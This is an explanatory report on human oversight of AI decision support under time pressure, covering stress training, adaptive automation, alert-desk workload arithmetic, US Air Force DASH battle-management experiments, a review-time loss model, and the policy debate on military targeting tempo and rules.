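*Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, 1998) describes a computer course on managing stress. In one lesson, a supervisor loses the data link that supplies aircraft altitudes and shouts at his colleagues, who become upset and stop working well together. In a second version, he relaxes his neck muscles, tells himself he can handle the problem and asks the team what happened. He learns that the radio frequency has changed and restores the link. Students practise these techniques on the computer before joining team exercises, which expose them to stress gradually.

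Another kind of training taught teams to coordinate with less talking as their workload rose, for example by anticipating what a colleague would need. In an experiment with 60 officers in teams of five, the training improved team performance, especially under high stress (Serfaty, 1996, *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*). Anticipation depends on people knowing each other's jobs, so the benefit may shrink in teams whose members change often.

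The full TADMUS training would have taken about 12.5 hours. Johnston, Paris and Smith (1999) cut it to about 5.5 hours for the programme's final experiment, described in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. They prioritised decision making and teamwork over stress management, even though the programme had begun with a concern about stress. They planned to compare eight teams that had both the displays and the training with eight that had neither. A better result for the first group would not have shown whether the displays or the training had helped, although five other teams had used the displays without the training.

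### Six guidelines for planning

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) proposes six guidelines that cover the whole plan for dividing work between people and software. The examples here apply them to a cyber security desk.

| Guideline | Example |
|---|---|
| Anticipation | Forecast a surge of alerts when a software flaw becomes public. |
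| Adaptive task allocation | Let software handle routine alerts during the surge. |
| Prepared routines | Write the steps for dealing with a stolen laptop before anyone loses one. |
| Adaptability of informing and performing | Hold routine messages until the analyst finishes a case. |
| Trust calibration | Prompt her to look for evidence against the software's conclusion. |
| Continuous monitoring | Track speed, errors and strain, and revise the plan when they get worse. |

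The guidelines come from a literature review and two expert workshops, not a trial. They are a useful checklist, but nobody has shown that following all six improves a team's performance.

### Thresholds, groups and delayed messages

A desk can use different alert thresholds for different systems. In the earlier example of a network with 10,000 events a day, suppose a tenth of the events and a tenth of the attacks involve critical servers. Using the sensitive setting for those servers and the strict one elsewhere would produce about 309 alerts a day, or 15.5 hours of work. This is about an hour and a half more than with the strict setting alone, and it raises detection on the critical servers from 80% to 95%. An attacker could still enter through a less protected machine, and someone has to keep the list of critical servers up to date.

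Grouping related alerts reduces the number of investigations without discarding any alerts. If one laptop triggers alerts for a foreign login, a large download and a new storage device, the software can present them as a single case. The analyst collects the laptop's records once instead of three times and can see how the events fit together. But the software may group an alert about a real theft with 20 harmless backup alerts, and an analyst who reads only the summary may then dismiss all 21. If the software splits one attack between two groups, two analysts may each see half of it. The review by Ndichu and colleagues found that few studies of such tools come from working security centres.

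Software can also hold back information while the operator is busy. Neerincx and colleagues call this dosed information sharing and cite earlier work on displays that adapt to a user's attention. An analyst who is deciding whether to disconnect a server might receive urgent messages immediately and the rest when she has finished. If 20 messages are waiting by then and each takes 15 seconds, she needs 5 minutes to catch up.

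Message filters need a careful rule for what counts as urgent. If a filter had ranked messages by their relevance to an expected attack during the Uruzgan operation, it could have delayed the reports of children. A safer rule would always let through evidence that contradicts the current assessment, provided the software can recognise it.

### Shifting tasks as workload changes

Adaptive automation gives software more of the work when the operator is overloaded and returns it when the situation is quieter. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2009) describes a design in which an officer and the software both assess every aircraft and ship, and the system stores their assessments separately. At the lowest level of automation, the officer can look up the software's assessment. At the next level, the software points out where the two disagree.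 Above that, it acts on its own assessment but alerts the officer, who can intervene. At the highest level, it takes over certain tasks completely. Because the software assesses every aircraft and ship throughout, it already has an assessment to work from when it takes over some of them.

The design also includes a backup for things an officer misses without being overloaded. For instance, the software steps in if an unidentified aircraft comes within a set distance, even if the officer's overall workload is moderate.

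*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) describes a test of adaptive automation with eight naval officers. It reports an overall efficiency effect of 60%, rising to 65% in the more complicated scenarios, and no negative side effects. In another paper, Neerincx and colleagues cite this as a significant gain in a real-world setting, but the officers appear to have worked on a simulated ship. Neerincx was also an author of both papers. Eight people are too few to rule out side effects. If a problem affected one officer in four, there would be a 10% chance that none of the eight had it.

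In what appears to be the same trial, de Greef and Arciszewski found that performance clearly improved with adaptive automation but that ratings of workload and trust did not differ, so the officers may not have felt any relief. Part of an efficiency gain could be work that the software did in the officers' place.

Runs without adaptive automation suggest another reason why the ratings did not change. Smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous contacts than conventional warfare scenarios, and officers responded more slowly and left more contacts waiting, but they rated their workload about the same. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers kept the load comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving distant contacts unidentified. One officer said afterwards that he should have given the highest workload rating for much of the time, because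 he had not finished the work. A system that helps only when operators feel overloaded may therefore give no help while important work is left undone.

### Heart rate, pupils and other triggers

Adaptive software needs a signal for when to take over. One option is to record an operator's normal heart rhythm, breathing or brain activity and shift tasks when the readings differ from that baseline by a set amount. De Greef and Arciszewski describe evidence that brain signals can drive such a system, but they warn that many conceptual and technical problems remain.

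Eye trackers can measure pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, and gaze direction, which shows which part of the screen a person is looking at. In the final TADMUS experiment, Johnston and colleagues planned to measure both 250 times a second to find out when and where on the display the tactical action officer was working hardest. They intended the data for research rather than for changing the display. A working system would face harder conditions. For example, a bright screen makes the pupils shrink however hard the person is thinking.

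Bodily signals also arrive late, because the body responds after workload has risen. They can show strain when an operator is coping well through extra effort, and help at that point could interrupt her unnecessarily. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* notes that such measures do not suit every setting, but that measuring only the environment misses changes in the people.

De Greef and Arciszewski combined several signals of overload, none of them physiological. Their system counts the contacts on the screen and how many are ambiguous, measures how quickly the officer responds, and tracks how often the officer and the software disagree. The last signal has a serious flaw when the software is wrong. If an officer correctly rejects a series of bad classifications, the system may treat the disagreement as a sign of overload and give the software more control.

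Monitoring people also conflicts with their privacy. Neerincx and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest work agreements that take account of personal values as well as performance. Such an agreement could specify who sees the readings and forbid their use in promotion decisions. Without one, operators might try to hide strain, as many of the cyber security staff in the earlier survey said they would.

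When the software takes over tasks, the change itself can confuse people. Suppose it takes routine alerts whenever the time ratio exceeds 0.9. If the ratio moves between 0.88 and 0.92, tasks will pass back and forth every few minutes, and the analyst will have to keep checking which ones are hers. A designer could make the software take the alerts at 0.9 but return them only when the ratio has stayed below 0.7 for ten minutes, although the analyst would then wait longer to get her work back. Announcing each change and keeping everything in the same place on the screen would also help.

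### Agreements made before the mission

A team can decide in advance how people and software will divide the work in a familiar situation. Designers call such a plan a "play", a term borrowed from sport. When an unknown aircraft approaches, for example, one person calls it by radio while the software compares its route with airline timetables. The team then does not have to divide the work under pressure, but they have to notice when the situation no longer fits the play.

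In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to fleets of uncrewed boats. Before a mission, the crew decides which actions need human approval and which the software may take on its own. For instance, the software might change a boat's course to avoid another boat and tell the operator afterwards. The crew can also lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to autonomous mode during the mission.

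Four naval experts evaluated interfaces based on the framework, and two of them saw the version that mixed levels of automation. The execution modes are still only a concept. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators might lose track of who is in control or rely too heavily on the software's early analysis. Their definition of human approval also lets the software act when a visible countdown ends, so an operator who is too busy to respond can approve an action by doing nothing. Patriot crews had the same problem with their 15-second veto. For an attack, the safer default is to cancel when the countdown ends.

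### Prompts and practice that expose bad advice

The software can hide its answer until the operator has recorded her own. In the alien puzzles described earlier, people who answered first followed bad advice less often under time pressure but took longer. The method fails if a busy operator enters anything just to see the software's answer. A desk might therefore use it only for serious decisions and check whether the first answers are better than guesses.

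Neerincx and colleagues suggest software that prompts operators to question its output and consider other explanations. They think this could be particularly valuable under time pressure, when people have little chance to reflect. But that is also when operators have the least time to answer questions, and the researchers advise keeping the extra effort to a minimum.

Instructors can also put wrong recommendations into exercises, which gives trainees more practice at catching errors than they would get in months of work with reliable software. Exercises should include attacks that the software fails to report, because Skitka's students kept missing such events even after instructors had explained automation bias. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but the experiment did not include this kind of training.

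The closest evidence comes from training with disruptions. In *Training adaptive teams*, 26 teams flew simulated drone missions after one of three kinds of training, and those whose training had forced them to coordinate in unfamiliar ways outperformed the others. This suggests that people benefit from practising with disruptions, but the disruptions in this study affected how team members worked together, not whether software gave them good advice.

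Too many planted errors could teach trainees to distrust good software. By the formula given earlier, software that is right 99% of the time will be right in 97% of its disagreements with an operator who is right 77% of the time. If she trained with a version that was right only 80% of the time, she may expect the software to be right in 54% of their disagreements and overrule it far too often. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees the software's real error rate and explaining that the exercise contains extra errors.

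A team can keep its analysts in practice by adding test cases to their real work. Six a day would give 120 results in 20 days, enough to estimate to within about 9 percentage points the share of errors they catch. The tests take time, and the system must reveal that a case is a test before anyone disconnects a real computer because of it.

### Staffing and caps

In the earlier queue model, two reviewers each received 20 detections an hour, and each detection took an average of 6 minutes from arrival to decision. If both reviewers instead took the next detection from a shared list, the average would fall to 3.6 minutes, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. The gain disappears if they cannot take each other's work because they have different skills or clearances.

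Organisations sometimes want better tools so that they can employ fewer people, which can cancel any reduction in workload. The 2010 study of naval officers lists staff reductions among the causes of higher workload on ships, and McCarthy and colleagues cite reduced manning as one reason for the Navy's interest in computer training.

Capping the number of decisions per reviewer can protect the time available for each decision. De Greef and Arciszewski describe a workload model in which people should not be occupied for more than 70% to 80% of the available time. At 75%, an eight-hour shift contains 6 hours of work, enough for 120 alerts at 3 minutes each. The cap has to be lower if the cases are harder, and it does not stop a reviewer from rushing through the alerts.

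If the limit is 120 cases, someone must also decide what happens to the 121st. An alert desk could pass it to an analyst on call. In a targeting cell, the case should stay unapproved until a reviewer has time for it.

### Redesigning one alert desk

The three analysts in the earlier example have 24 hours a day between them, but their 590 alerts take 29.5 hours. Suppose the desk keeps its sensitive threshold and groups the alerts into 300 cases. Each case takes 4 minutes, plus half a minute to check for alerts that do not belong in it. These figures and those in the table are invented, so a real desk would need to measure its own.

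| Change | What it shortens | Minutes saved a day | New task | Minutes added a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group the alerts into 300 cases | Collecting the same records repeatedly | 570 | Looking for alerts in the wrong group | 150 |
| Let software close 50 low-risk cases at busy times | The whole investigation | 225 | Checking 10 of them the next day | 45 |
| Prepare routines for 100 common cases | Collecting records and writing up decisions | 150 | Keeping the routines up to date | 20 |
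| Ask for a first judgment in 40 serious cases | Nothing | 0 | Recording the first answer | 20 |
| Add six test cases | Nothing | 0 | Investigating them | 27 |
| Total | | 945 | | 262 |

The work falls to 1,087 minutes (18.1 hours), and the time ratio falls from 1.23 to 0.75. The new tasks use up more than a quarter of the time saved. Two of the changes save no time but help the desk catch and count errors that faster work might hide.

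The three analysts now handle 266 cases a day, including the tests and the next-day checks, at about 4 minutes each. A cap of 90 cases per analyst would allow 270 a day. An extra 25 cases in one day would put the desk 21 over that limit, and it would need a fourth analyst on call.

Before the redesign, the analysts had time to open alerts for about 77 of the 95 detected attacks. If the software wrongly closes two attacks among its 50 cases, the analysts can now reach the other 93. They will still be worse off than before if they overlook more than 16 of these, perhaps because an attack was hidden in a group of harmless alerts or because a prepared routine did not fit it. The six test cases should therefore include both kinds of mistake.

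A manager who notices only that the work has fallen from 29.5 hours to 18.1 might decide that the desk needs two analysts instead of three. Two analysts would have 16 hours a day between them, which gives a time ratio of 1.13, so they would have to start leaving cases unopened again.

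## Weighing speed against error and strain

Commanders who use AI decision support to act sooner risk more errors. A manager makes a similar trade by cutting an alert desk from three analysts to two, which saves money but means more missed attacks. To judge whether the speed is worth the errors, commanders need to know how much time the software saves and how often its output is usable. Some of the most detailed public figures come from the US Air Force.

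### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, programmers write and revise software while air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat, test it in simulated battles.

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, gives the official account of the first event, held that April. Battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with software that suggested possible actions, from attack to rescue. Their average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The software produced three times as many valid options as people did alone, with a similar error rate. The order of the runs may have made the software look more helpful than it was, because the battle managers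 had already practised on one scenario before using it.

In the Air Force's July 2025 DASH wargame, the task was to choose the best weapon for each target. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude later described a much larger gain in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He says that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about 8 seconds, which is about 400 times as many plans per minute.

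Claude added that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not allowing for the right sensor in particular weather. Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and he estimated that a single correction would have raised this to over 90%.

These speeds do not include the time needed to check every plan carefully. If an officer needs 2 minutes to check each one, ten plans take her 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. If she checks only the three that the software ranks highest, she finishes in 6 minutes and still saves 10 minutes.

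At the third event, in September 2025, people and software drew up whole plans, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were usable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were usable.

The 97% rate came from one of seven tools, and the Air Force did not publish the others' rates. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund says the company behind that tool had converted all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could use. The published time of under a minute does not appear to include that work, which someone would have to repeat in a war as new information arrived.

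The people were also at a disadvantage, so their 48% is a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do familiar work. They had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and many of the problems involved ships, spacecraft or electronic warfare, which most of them had not trained for. The organisers also deliberately put them under stress. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing these plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

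An experiment in May 2026 linked the tools for all three tasks. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia says that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that it could now do five or six in that time. Some of the gain may have come from the week's practice. The team used the time saved to do more tasks, so each one got only about 10 minutes.

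| Event | People alone | With software, or software alone | Published results on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No time published | Decision time fell to about a seventh | Errors similar to people's |
| July 2025 | Three plans in 16 minutes | Ten plans in 8 seconds | Errors similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| September 2025 | 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48% usable, best tool 97% |
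| May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes a task | Five or six tasks in that time | None |
| July 2026 | None published | None published | None |

### Workload data without published scores

The Air Force measured workload in at least some of these experiments. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the 711th Human Performance Wing, a military research unit, collected workload data at the July 2025 event. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes specialists analysing such data on 22 July 2026. None of these official accounts includes a workload score.

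Elizabeth Frost, who led the research laboratory's part of the July 2026 event, said it had demonstrated that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". Henley quotes her in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* as saying that both data and observation supported the conclusion that battle managers in the air and space forces face the same mental challenges. But without the scores, outsiders cannot tell how much effort the software saved, or whether operators still felt their workload was lighter when they handled five times as many tasks.

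Operators seem to like the tools. Frost told the Dayton Daily News, in *Air Force advances AI tools*, that some had said they would love to have them tomorrow, but that the tools were "not perfect". People can prefer a faster tool and still overlook its mistakes, so the operators' approval is not evidence that they checked the tools' plans well.

### A model of review time

Suppose an officer reviews a recommendation for t seconds before she acts on it. A longer review catches more errors but also causes more delay. A simple model adds the two costs:

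expected loss = p·e^(−kt)·C + c·t

Here p is the error rate without review, and k is the rate at which review removes errors. C is the loss from an error, and c is the loss from each second of delay. The first term is the average loss from errors that review misses, and the second is the loss from waiting.

Suppose p is 0.1, so one recommendation in ten is wrong. Suppose also that k is 0.05, so every 14 seconds of review halves the remaining errors, and that C is 1,000 units. Without review, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units.

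The officer should stop when another second of review would prevent no more loss than it causes. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives:

best review time = ln(k·p·C ÷ c) ÷ k

With these figures, k·p·C is 5, so the first second of review prevents a loss of about 5. If each second of delay causes a loss of 5 or more, the best review time is zero.

| Cost of each second's delay | Best review time | Errors that get through | Loss at best time | Loss with a fixed 20-second review |
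|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78 seconds | 0.2% | 10 | 39 |
| 1 | 32 seconds | 2% | 52 | 57 |
| 5 | 0 seconds | 10% | 100 | 137 |

When delay does moderate harm, a fixed 20-second review is nearly as good as the best review time. When delay does little harm, the fixed review leads to about four times the minimum loss, and when delay does very great harm, it is worse than acting at once. A single review time for every decision is therefore hard to justify.

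Suppose a software update halves the error rate to 5% and the penalty for each second of review stays at 1. The model's best review time falls from 32 seconds to 18, but 2% of recommendations are still wrong after review. An officer who followed the model would therefore use the whole improvement to decide faster. To reduce wrongful strikes instead, the organisation would have to keep the review at 32 seconds, which would lower the errors to 1%.

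### Fatigue, queues and unknown error rates

The model treats k as fixed, but a tired officer probably finds errors more slowly. If k halves to 0.025, the best review time rises only to 37 seconds, while the share of errors that get through doubles to 4%. If k falls to 0.01, the best time is zero, because her review no longer catches enough errors to justify the delay. A commander could take that as a reason to abolish the review, when he should replace the tired officer. The formula also leaves out her exhaustion and any later guilt over a strike.

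The officer cannot catch some errors by reviewing only the material on her screen. Spending longer on the outdated database entry for the Minab school would not have corrected it, so k depends on which evidence she checks.

Delay does more harm when there is a queue, because time spent on one recommendation holds up the ones behind it. Suppose recommendations arrive at random, 90 an hour on average, and the officer spends 32 seconds on each. She is busy for 48 minutes of every hour, and the average time from arrival to decision is 99 seconds. If each second of that time adds 1 to the loss, the total loss is 119, which is worse than with no review. Her best review time is now about 18 seconds, which leaves 4% of recommendations wrong. If a second reviewer takes half of the arrivals, the best review time rises to 24 seconds and the errors fall to 3%. A staff shortage can therefore make a hasty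 review look like the best choice.

The error rate is often uncertain. Suppose it is estimated at 2% in tests before a war. If each second of delay adds 1 to the loss, the best review time is zero. But if the true rate in combat is 10%, skipping the review leads to a loss of 100 instead of 52. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced something like this, because their software's rules for recognising a missile turned out to be too broad. To notice such a change, an organisation has to keep reviewing some recommendations even when review seems unnecessary based on its estimates.

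### Do lives and delay share a scale?

Many people would object more fundamentally that the model weighs lives against time. When C is 1,000 and c is 1, delaying a commander by 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, is as bad in the model as one error, even if that error is a strike on a family. Nobody has a good way to choose these values, and the person who chooses them does not bear the loss.

Delay can also kill people. A missile launcher that escapes may fire at a town an hour later, and a commander who refuses to compare the risks must still decide whether to wait. But this argument applies only when delay puts people in danger, so it does not justify treating a missed output goal as comparable to a death.

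An alternative is to set a limit on errors first and then work as fast as the limit allows. In the model, the time needed is ln(p ÷ limit) ÷ k. To bring errors down from 10% to 1%, the officer needs 46 seconds, however much each second of delay matters. This avoids having to put a value on delay, although someone still has to choose the limit. It also reveals a conflict between the limit and the time available, which the first version hides. If only 20 seconds are available, she can't meet the limit, so she must hold fire or her commander must openly accept more risk.

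### Time short by nature and time short by choice

The harm from delay depends on why time is short. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent scarcity of time, which physical events cause, from induced scarcity, which superiors cause when they expect people to keep up with the software.

Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and supporters of AI hope that processing sensor data faster will leave leaders more of that time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this because even a very accurate system may occasionally report missiles that do not exist, and acting on such a report could start a nuclear war. People would therefore have to check each alarm, which could be slow because machine learning systems can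 make mistakes that no human observer would make and often cannot show why they reached a conclusion. If software saved 2 minutes of processing but needed 3 minutes of extra checks, leaders would have one minute less to decide.

It is unknown whether that would happen. Officers also have to check alarms from existing sensors, so only the additional checking should be counted as a delay caused by the AI, and Amoroso and colleagues give no timings for it. Software might shorten the check by comparing radar and satellite data quickly. A trial would need to measure the time from the first signal to a confirmed warning, not just the processing time.

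Even here, part of the time pressure comes from policy. The flight time of incoming missiles is fixed, but it sets a deadline for retaliation only if a government plans to launch its own missiles before they land. A government that could still retaliate after an attack would have longer to find out whether the alarm was real.

To illustrate induced scarcity, Amoroso and colleagues use disputed press accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza. According to these accounts, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. An anonymous source described the work as "like a factory" and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. In the model, an output goal has the same effect on an officer as a higher cost of delay, because each second counts against her even though the enemy has not become any quicker.

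Amoroso and colleagues conclude that this practice violated the duty to take precautions in attack. Their legal argument depends on the reports being accurate, which the Israeli military denies. The distinction holds without that case, since the hurry before the Minab strike was also a choice.

In many decisions, only part of the time pressure is inherent. A mobile launcher can drive away, but if an officer has 30 seconds to decide because nine other targets are waiting, her superiors could give her more time by adding reviewers. A useful test is to ask what would happen if the decision waited another ten minutes. If the only effect would be fewer targets approved that day, the time pressure comes from her superiors' choices.

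### The case for a higher tempo

The Pentagon wants to raise its tempo, the rate at which it makes decisions and acts on them. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal, and that the 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work around current AI. The reasoning is that a side that decides later will find its targets gone or come under attack first.

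Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, makes a similar argument about network defence. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, he says that attackers will use AI whatever rules the United States adopts, and that defenders must not let fear keep them from using it too. This is persuasive for an attack that spreads through a network in minutes, because a slow defence would also harm people.

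Speed may protect headquarters staff. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* argues that AI would allow smaller headquarters, which can spread out and are harder for an enemy to find. It describes Agent Network, a Pentagon system launched in June 2026 that turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds and leaves people to choose targets.

A faster decision helps only if it changes the outcome and is still a good decision. An opponent's fast missiles justify a quick air defence decision, but not a quick decision about a building that has stood in the same place for years. Smaller staffs also have fewer people to notice a mistake or take over from a colleague. *The Machine Staff* acknowledges this risk and proposes keeping most of the people who coordinate information and answer for it, while cutting the work of producing it. It also recommends that the Pentagon first test the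 idea in one headquarters. A test that measured only speed would miss the main danger of unnoticed mistakes and overworked staff.

### The case for slowing down

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, favours tactical patience, where forces wait and observe for longer when they can. In the review model, waiting is most valuable when each second of delay does little harm and the first impression is unreliable.

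A few seconds can be enough to prevent a mistaken shooting. Military Times reports that a congressional hearing in September 2026 opened with an example from Iraq. In 2004 Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software that correctly identified the gun would still have misjudged the men as a threat.

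However, Ellison's pause could have killed his whole squad if the men had been attackers, and people seldom tell stories about the times when waiting went wrong. He could also see the man's face, whereas a reviewer looking at a grey shape in a drone video may learn nothing from another minute.

Waiting also achieves little if nobody uses the time. The ground commander in Uruzgan held off for hours, yet the crew and the command posts did not resolve their disagreement about who was in the vehicles. Supporters of tactical patience can answer that a short delay would at least have given them the chance, but whoever orders a wait needs to specify what to find out, such as whether a child is in the second vehicle, and someone needs the authority to stop the attack.

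### The case for redesigning oversight

A third group of proposals is meant to keep human review from becoming a formality as software speeds up analysis. At the September hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system.

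Amoroso and colleagues propose interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and flag cases where they may be relying on software too much. They also want commanders to define who is responsible for what. At present, an officer may be blamed if she wrongly overrules the software, but can blame the software if she accepts bad advice. That gives her a reason to approve even when she has doubts and enough time to check. The training they propose would teach scepticism about the software as well as how to operate it.

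Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands US Army Cyber Command, told an Army conference in October 2026 that his staff decide for each task whether an AI agent may do it alone or whether "a human should check" it. People are still involved in all of the work, and he expects to give the agents more freedom as they prove reliable. This could free people's time for the decisions that need it most. But comparing agents' work each day with what they were supposed to do will not reveal a rare error unless the people checking look for one.

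Other witnesses at the hearing wanted better records. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said the Pentagon should review past operations to find out whether AI-assisted systems identified the right targets. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, since the law does not specifically require them to. Such records would help replace invented values of p in a model with measured ones.

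Redesign is also difficult. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and a scholar of military ethics, warned that it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation. The organisations that would do the work have also shrunk. A May 2026 review by the Pentagon's inspector general, cited by Military Times, found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and funding for its data platform, and that its senior committee had stopped meeting.

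Feldstein himself gives the most serious reply, which is that commanders decide how much civilian harm they will accept before the software is even turned on. If that limit is high, a well-rested officer with plenty of time and a clear display may approve the same strike as a hurried one. Better oversight can reduce mistakes in identifying targets, but it cannot correct a limit that permits too much harm.

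### What current rules require

The main US rule on human judgment is a 2023 Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Under it, fully and partly autonomous weapons must allow the people in charge of them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Decision support falls partly outside the debate over autonomous weapons, because a person still orders the attack when software only recommends a target. The witnesses in September were worried that this person may meet the formal requirement but have too little time to judge anything.

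The law of war applies to an attack whatever tools the planners used. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the time available, so a commander who chose a rushed schedule might argue that a longer check was impossible. The distinction between inherent and induced scarcity suggests that he should not be able to rely on a shortage of time he created.

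In 2021 the ICRC said that people controlling autonomous weapons must be able to assess whether a weapon will strike only lawful targets and to intervene if necessary, which requires limits on how long, how widely and on what scale forces use it. Amoroso and colleagues adapt this to decision support, proposing that people must be able to judge whether the software's description of the situation is true, form a considered view of its recommendations and reject them. The law does not currently require this, but they would like a treaty to do so, or national military manuals if states cannot agree on one.

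The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and will require high-risk systems to come with measures that help the people overseeing them stay aware of it. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect an officer reviewing targets.

None of these texts sets a minimum review time or a maximum workload for operators, though classified rules of engagement or a unit's own procedures might.

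The software could easily enforce a minimum review time by recording when an officer opened and approved each file, but she could meet it by opening the file and waiting. A workload limit is harder to set because researchers have not agreed on what score is too high. Mysyshyn's proposal to test under realistic time pressure could lead to a more direct rule. Before a unit used the software, its officers would review recommendations at the pace expected in war, some of them with known errors. If the officers missed too many errors, the unit would have to slow down or add reviewers.
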